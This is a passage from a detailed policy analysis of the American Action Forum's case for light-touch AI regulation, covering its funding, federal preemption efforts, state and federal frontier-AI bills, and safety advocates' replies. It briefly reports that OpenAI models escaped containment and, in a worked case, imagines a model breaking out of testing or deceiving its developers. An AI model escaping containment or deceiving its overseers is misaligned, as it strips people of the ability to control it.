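AAF does not have to publish the names of its donors. Other nonprofits do have to list the grants they make, however, and Grantable's *American Action Forum Inc* page adds up those grants from tax filings. It shows $4.9 million from 21 grantmakers between 2020 and 2024:

- **American Action Network:** $1.25 million in four grants
- **Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade association:** $1.165 million in five grants
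- **America First Works, a pro-Trump advocacy group:** $600,000 in a single grant in 2020
- **Charles Koch Institute, a libertarian-leaning foundation:** $250,000

AAN and PhRMA together account for about half of the total. None of the four is a technology company, and PhRMA is presumably interested in AAF's health care work. But the list is far from complete. AAF took in almost $4 million in the year to June 2024 alone, so $4.9 million over about five years is probably a minority of its income. Gifts from individuals and direct payments from companies would not appear in other nonprofits' filings.

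AAN does not have to name its donors publicly either. If an AI company gave money to AAN and AAN then made a grant to AAF, the public would see only the grant. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the filings could not rule it out.

Some companies voluntarily disclose part of their giving. Google (2025) lists the politically active groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team. The list includes AEI and Americans for Tax Reform, whose president signed the January 2026 coalition letter, but it doesn't give amounts. A contribution is also poor evidence that a company influenced a group's views, since companies tend to fund people who already agree with them.

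### What happened to preemption

AAF and its allies may not be very influential, since Congress has not passed the preemption law they want even though Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2025 and 2026.

The House passed the budget bill, including the moratorium, by a single vote in May 2025. In the Senate, the provision faced the Byrd rule, which keeps measures without a real budget effect out of a bill that can pass by simple majority. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore wanted to tie the moratorium to federal money. *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described how the committee rewrote the text so that states would have to comply to get funds from a federal broadband program.

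The rewrite did not satisfy other Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about children online and about musicians, whose voices her state had protected from AI imitation. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost. It was still a poor result for an idea backed by the White House, several large technology companies and much of the center-right policy world.

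House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption late in the year, this time by attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not preempt those laws by itself. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt them. Obernolte's GAAIA draft followed in June and combined narrower preemption with duties on developers, but Congress has not passed it.

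Republicans disagree about what AI regulation should do as well as how much of it there should be. Cruz wants to free AI companies from many rules and proposed in September 2025 to let them apply for waivers from federal ones, but he also sponsored the CHATBOT Act, which includes duties to protect children. Obernolte wants one national standard and is willing to accept binding duties to get it. Josh Hawley of Missouri distrusts the large technology companies and, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to put their systems through a federal evaluation program before release. Blackburn objected that the moratorium would leave particular groups of people exposed. AAF's main argument, that different state laws raise compliance costs, does little to address her concerns or Hawley's.

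Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, the result on which Thierer and Londoño based their differing forecasts, and they take control in January. That will probably make the allies' work harder, because the majority party chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and invite most of the witnesses. A Democrat would then replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Free-market witnesses will still appear, since the minority party can usually invite some. Thierer, for example, testified in June 2024 to a committee with a Democratic chairman. But these witnesses may well spend more time responding to Democrats' proposals than promoting their own.

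### Why agreement is weak evidence

Some of what Republicans have done matches AAF's view. At the May 2025 hearing, John Joyce of Pennsylvania read a statement for Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, that praised a new law against nonconsensual sexual images, including deepfakes. According to the committee's transcript, the statement described this approach as "targeting a specific harm with a narrowly tailored law" where existing statutes fell short. AAF had recommended almost exactly this approach in its 2020 comment to the White House budget office, which also used the words "narrowly tailored."

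Guthrie's remarks are weak evidence that AAF persuaded him, because many other people make the same arguments. "Narrowly tailored" is a stock phrase among American lawyers, and the US Chamber of Commerce's witness made a similar point at the same hearing when he criticized Europe for adding AI rules without first looking for gaps in existing law. The argument about a patchwork is even more common. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who called the moratorium a giveaway to the technology industry, said in the same speech that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers.

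The order of events also makes AAF's influence harder to establish. AAF endorsed the White House's draft principles in January 2020, after their release. It called for a national framework in July 2025, two months after the House voted for the moratorium. In both cases, AAF may have been responding to policy more than shaping it.

AAF's 2020 comment is the best candidate for testing its influence, because it addressed a specific draft that officials could still change. The budget office issued its final guidance that November. A researcher could compare the two versions and look for changes that AAF had requested and other commenters had not.

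## How AI safety advocates answer the light-touch case

AI safety advocates think AAF's case for light-touch regulation is wrong about frontier models. They argue mostly about bills and the light-touch position in general, so their criticism applies to AAF only where AAF makes the same argument, and it does not judge the group as a whole.

Charlie Bullock is a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. But he thought passing it as drafted would do more harm than good because it would block too many state laws in return. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also opposed the preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the complaint that the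 draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, has similar objections to the bill that followed the draft.

### The binding rules on offer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for most of the others. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must publish safety frameworks and update them every year. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

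New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law have substantially identical transparency rules, according to Bullock. Illinois also requires outside audits, and New York gives its financial regulator some power to write further rules.

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose requirements increase with the size of the company. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it by the day of release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million, must also follow a published safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it does. Once spending reaches $10 billion and revenue passes $5 billion, a licensed auditor must judge whether the safeguards are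 good enough. FAI pointed out that only these largest companies would face that last test. A company in the middle tier could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A first order could last at most 45 days. Officials could not restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, which would make it harder to repeat the improvised export-control order against Anthropic.

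| Measure | Status | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Similar duties, plus some rulemaking power |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Similar duties, plus outside audits |
| GAAIA | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal duties and broad three-year preemption |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Tiered duties, emergency orders, narrower preemption |
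| Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | November 2026 | Stronger state laws survive; officials can order corrections |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Bipartisan safety proposal |

The House referred the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

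The SAFE AI Act is at an even earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on November 19. For now, the outline may matter mainly because a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, put her name to it.

### Does existing law cover most harms?

AAF wants regulators to use existing law first, and Thierer told Congress that the law on defective products already applies to AI. Existing law works reasonably well when the harm is limited and traceable. For example, a bank that uses a biased model to refuse loans is easy to find and can afford to pay for the harm.

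Lawsuits work much less well for a catastrophe than for smaller harms. If a model helps someone shut down hospitals across several states, the attacker may be abroad, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. A lawsuit would also come only after people had died. The threat of one gives companies some reason to be careful, but it doesn't give the government a way to learn what a model can do before its release.

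The government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 supports the advocates. Officials found an existing law to use, but Bullock observed that the problem had apparently caught them by surprise, that Congress had not designed export controls with frontier models in mind, and that Anthropic received no due process. He was unsure whether the order was wise, but he objected to the method, much as AAF and Cato did.

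Center-right analysts reply that much of the danger arises where people use AI. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, AEI's Howell (2026) argued that managing risk in every industry that applies AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. This argument is persuasive for medicine or lending, where the regulator knows far more about the work than an AI company does. It also partly holds for cyberattacks, since a hospital with old, unpatched software is vulnerable whatever developers do.

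One developer can delay a dangerous model, but thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies cannot all repair their systems in the week after its release. Howell's argument supports both repairing systems and delaying dangerous models, so it is a poor reason to leave developers without duties.

### Uncertainty and the cost of waiting

In its 2020 comment, AAF reserved regulatory action for catastrophic harms that were "highly probable." AI safety advocates answer that sensible people insure against unlikely disasters too. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that a frontier model would contribute to a cyberattack costing $50 billion, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. A rule that reduced that chance by a tenth would be worth $50 million a year, even though most years would pass without an attack.

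The FRONTIER Act uses roughly this reasoning. Its auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

A supporter of light regulation can fairly reply that the 1 percent is invented, and that invented probabilities can justify almost any rule. Bosch's point about lost benefits also applies, because a delayed model might have found a cure or prevented an accident, though nobody has good numbers for these benefits either.

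Uncertainty is therefore a better argument for some rules than for others. Requiring a company that has spent $1 billion on AI to record its test results adds very little to its costs and gives the government information that reduces the uncertainty. A licensing system that could delay every new model for a year would need much better evidence to justify it.

Bullock argued that the government cannot build the expertise to regulate a complicated technology in days or even months, so it has to begin before it knows exactly which rules it will need. He thought serious national security risks might arrive within two years. His argument does not depend on that estimate, since a government that starts hiring after an accident will be late whenever the accident happens.

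Frontier risk is also less speculative than it was in 2020. Bullock traced the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped containment. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill, introduced days later, that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced systems. These events make AAF's old description of warnings about catastrophe as dystopian look dated, though they do not show that a catastrophe is probable.

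### Small firms, state laws and China

Thierer's developer in a dorm room is a poor example of someone frontier rules would burden. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes far more money than a student or an ordinary startup has, and most of the FRONTIER Act's duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion.

This answer has a gap, though. The bill counts the computing used to train an original model together with the computing used to modify it later, so a startup that adapted someone else's very large open model might arguably have to publish a report and monitor for incidents. Congress could fix this with a clearer definition.

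The bill would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That protects small firms from a gradual extension of the law. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them in.

The patchwork argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. If the California, New York and Illinois transparency rules are nearly identical, a developer should be able to meet most of their requirements with one framework. The argument is stronger where states add different audit requirements, as R Street warned in 2025.

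Bullock agrees with AAF that the federal government should lead, because no state can match its expertise. He objects to how much state law GAAIA would remove. The draft would preempt laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and he expects courts to consider what a law does as well as its wording. In a 2012 case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down state rules on how chatbots treat children.

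Bullock worried even more about laws that states have not written yet. State legislatures have acted on AI much faster than Congress, so a three-year ban could leave models released in 2029 subject to rules written in 2026. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner, complained that the draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this. It would preempt state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, and would leave states free to protect children. This is close to the trade of state frontier laws for equivalent federal ones that Bullock had said would be a very reasonable compromise. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the act the "strongest ai safety proposal to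 date."

ARI was less satisfied, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while a market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The dates in the bill support this. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and the strictest audits would begin up to a year after the first suitable auditor received a license. If courts read the preemption clause as its sponsors intend, California would have to stop enforcing its framework rule months before the federal one took effect. Congress could solve this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

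The light-touch argument about China depends on how much a rule slows American companies. A report that a company may publish on release day should slow it very little, and a duty to protect model weights could help the United States by making them harder to steal. Mandatory approval before release would be riskier. But the lack of a clear law can hurt companies too, as Anthropic found in June.

### Are transparency and voluntary testing enough?

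A company can comply with a transparency law without disclosing much. Bullock cited xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Bullock doesn't think SB 53 should have been stricter, but he wants federal officials to be able to set a minimum quality for these documents.

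Audits have a related weakness. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. GAAIA would address this through licensing and conflict-of-interest rules, but Bullock found it unclear what would happen if an auditor reported that a company's safeguards were inadequate. The company might satisfy the law simply by hiring the auditor and opening its files.

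AAF has similar doubts about GAAIA, but Bullock asked for a clear power to enforce auditors' recommendations, while AAF did not propose a remedy.

Voluntary testing has been federal policy since June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order gave agencies two months to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a scheme that lets developers give the government early access to a new model. The government gets up to 30 days with the model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Mills (2026) noted in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

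The order covers only cyber risks, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not need review if it posed no cyber risk. "Voluntary" may also be misleading, because few companies will want to refuse a government that buys their products and controls their exports. A voluntary scheme can also give companies too little protection. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute welcomed the rejection of licensing but warned that the order set no firm deadline for deciding whether a model was subject to review. Officials could use that gap to favor some companies over others.

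ARI wanted Congress to debate the harder question of whether developers should make their own decisions about releasing high-risk models when they have a strong incentive to release them. The best reply comes from Cato, which worries that officials with a veto would use it against companies they dislike. The June order makes that worry difficult to dismiss. The FRONTIER Act's compromise is to let companies release models without permission but let the government stop them in an emergency, provided it gives written reasons and the company has a right to a hearing.

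That compromise needs capable officials. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the bill would give the work to a new and probably underpowered office instead of building on CAISI. It also argued that the office would struggle to write its main rules within 180 days.

### A worked case: a model that can hack unaided

Suppose one of the largest AI companies is three weeks from releasing a new model. In a final test, the model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used operating system and writes a program to exploit it, with no human help.

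Existing federal law alone would not require the company to tell the government or delay the release. The company could not use the model to break into other people's computers or lie to customers about the model's safety, but it could start selling the model the next morning. The Commerce Department could impose export controls, as it did in June, if it found out in time. A state law, SB 53, would require the company to publish its risk assessment before release.

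Under the executive order, the company could offer the model for government testing or legally refuse. Thirty days would run past its planned release date, so taking part might delay the release. If the company agreed, the government would learn about the danger, but the order would give it no new power to block the release.

GAAIA would make the company follow its own published framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model with this ability, the company would have to hold it back or risk a fine. If the framework allowed release with safeguards, the company could go ahead after publishing its risk assessment. An auditor might object later, but the consequences would be uncertain, as Bullock described.

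The FRONTIER Act would impose similar duties, but the test result would not by itself count as a "critical safety incident." The bill's definition covers stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and some kinds of deception by a model. The company would have to report the incident within 72 hours if the model had broken out of the test. If the model had only shown that it could attack other systems, the company could wait until release day to publish a redacted assessment and send officials the full version.

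The licensed auditor is the more likely source of an early warning. If it decided that the new ability invalidated its previous assessment, it would have seven days to tell the government. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the release. To do either, the auditor would have to know about the test. The company must give it access to records on request, but the auditor has to know what to ask for. Trahan's November revision would also let officials order corrections, and any stronger state rules would still apply.

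An engineer at the company who thought the release was reckless might be the only person willing to warn the government. GAAIA would protect that engineer only for reporting a violation of federal law, and releasing the model might be legal. ARI found no route for whistleblowers in the FRONTIER Act. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover the engineer, because it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken the law.
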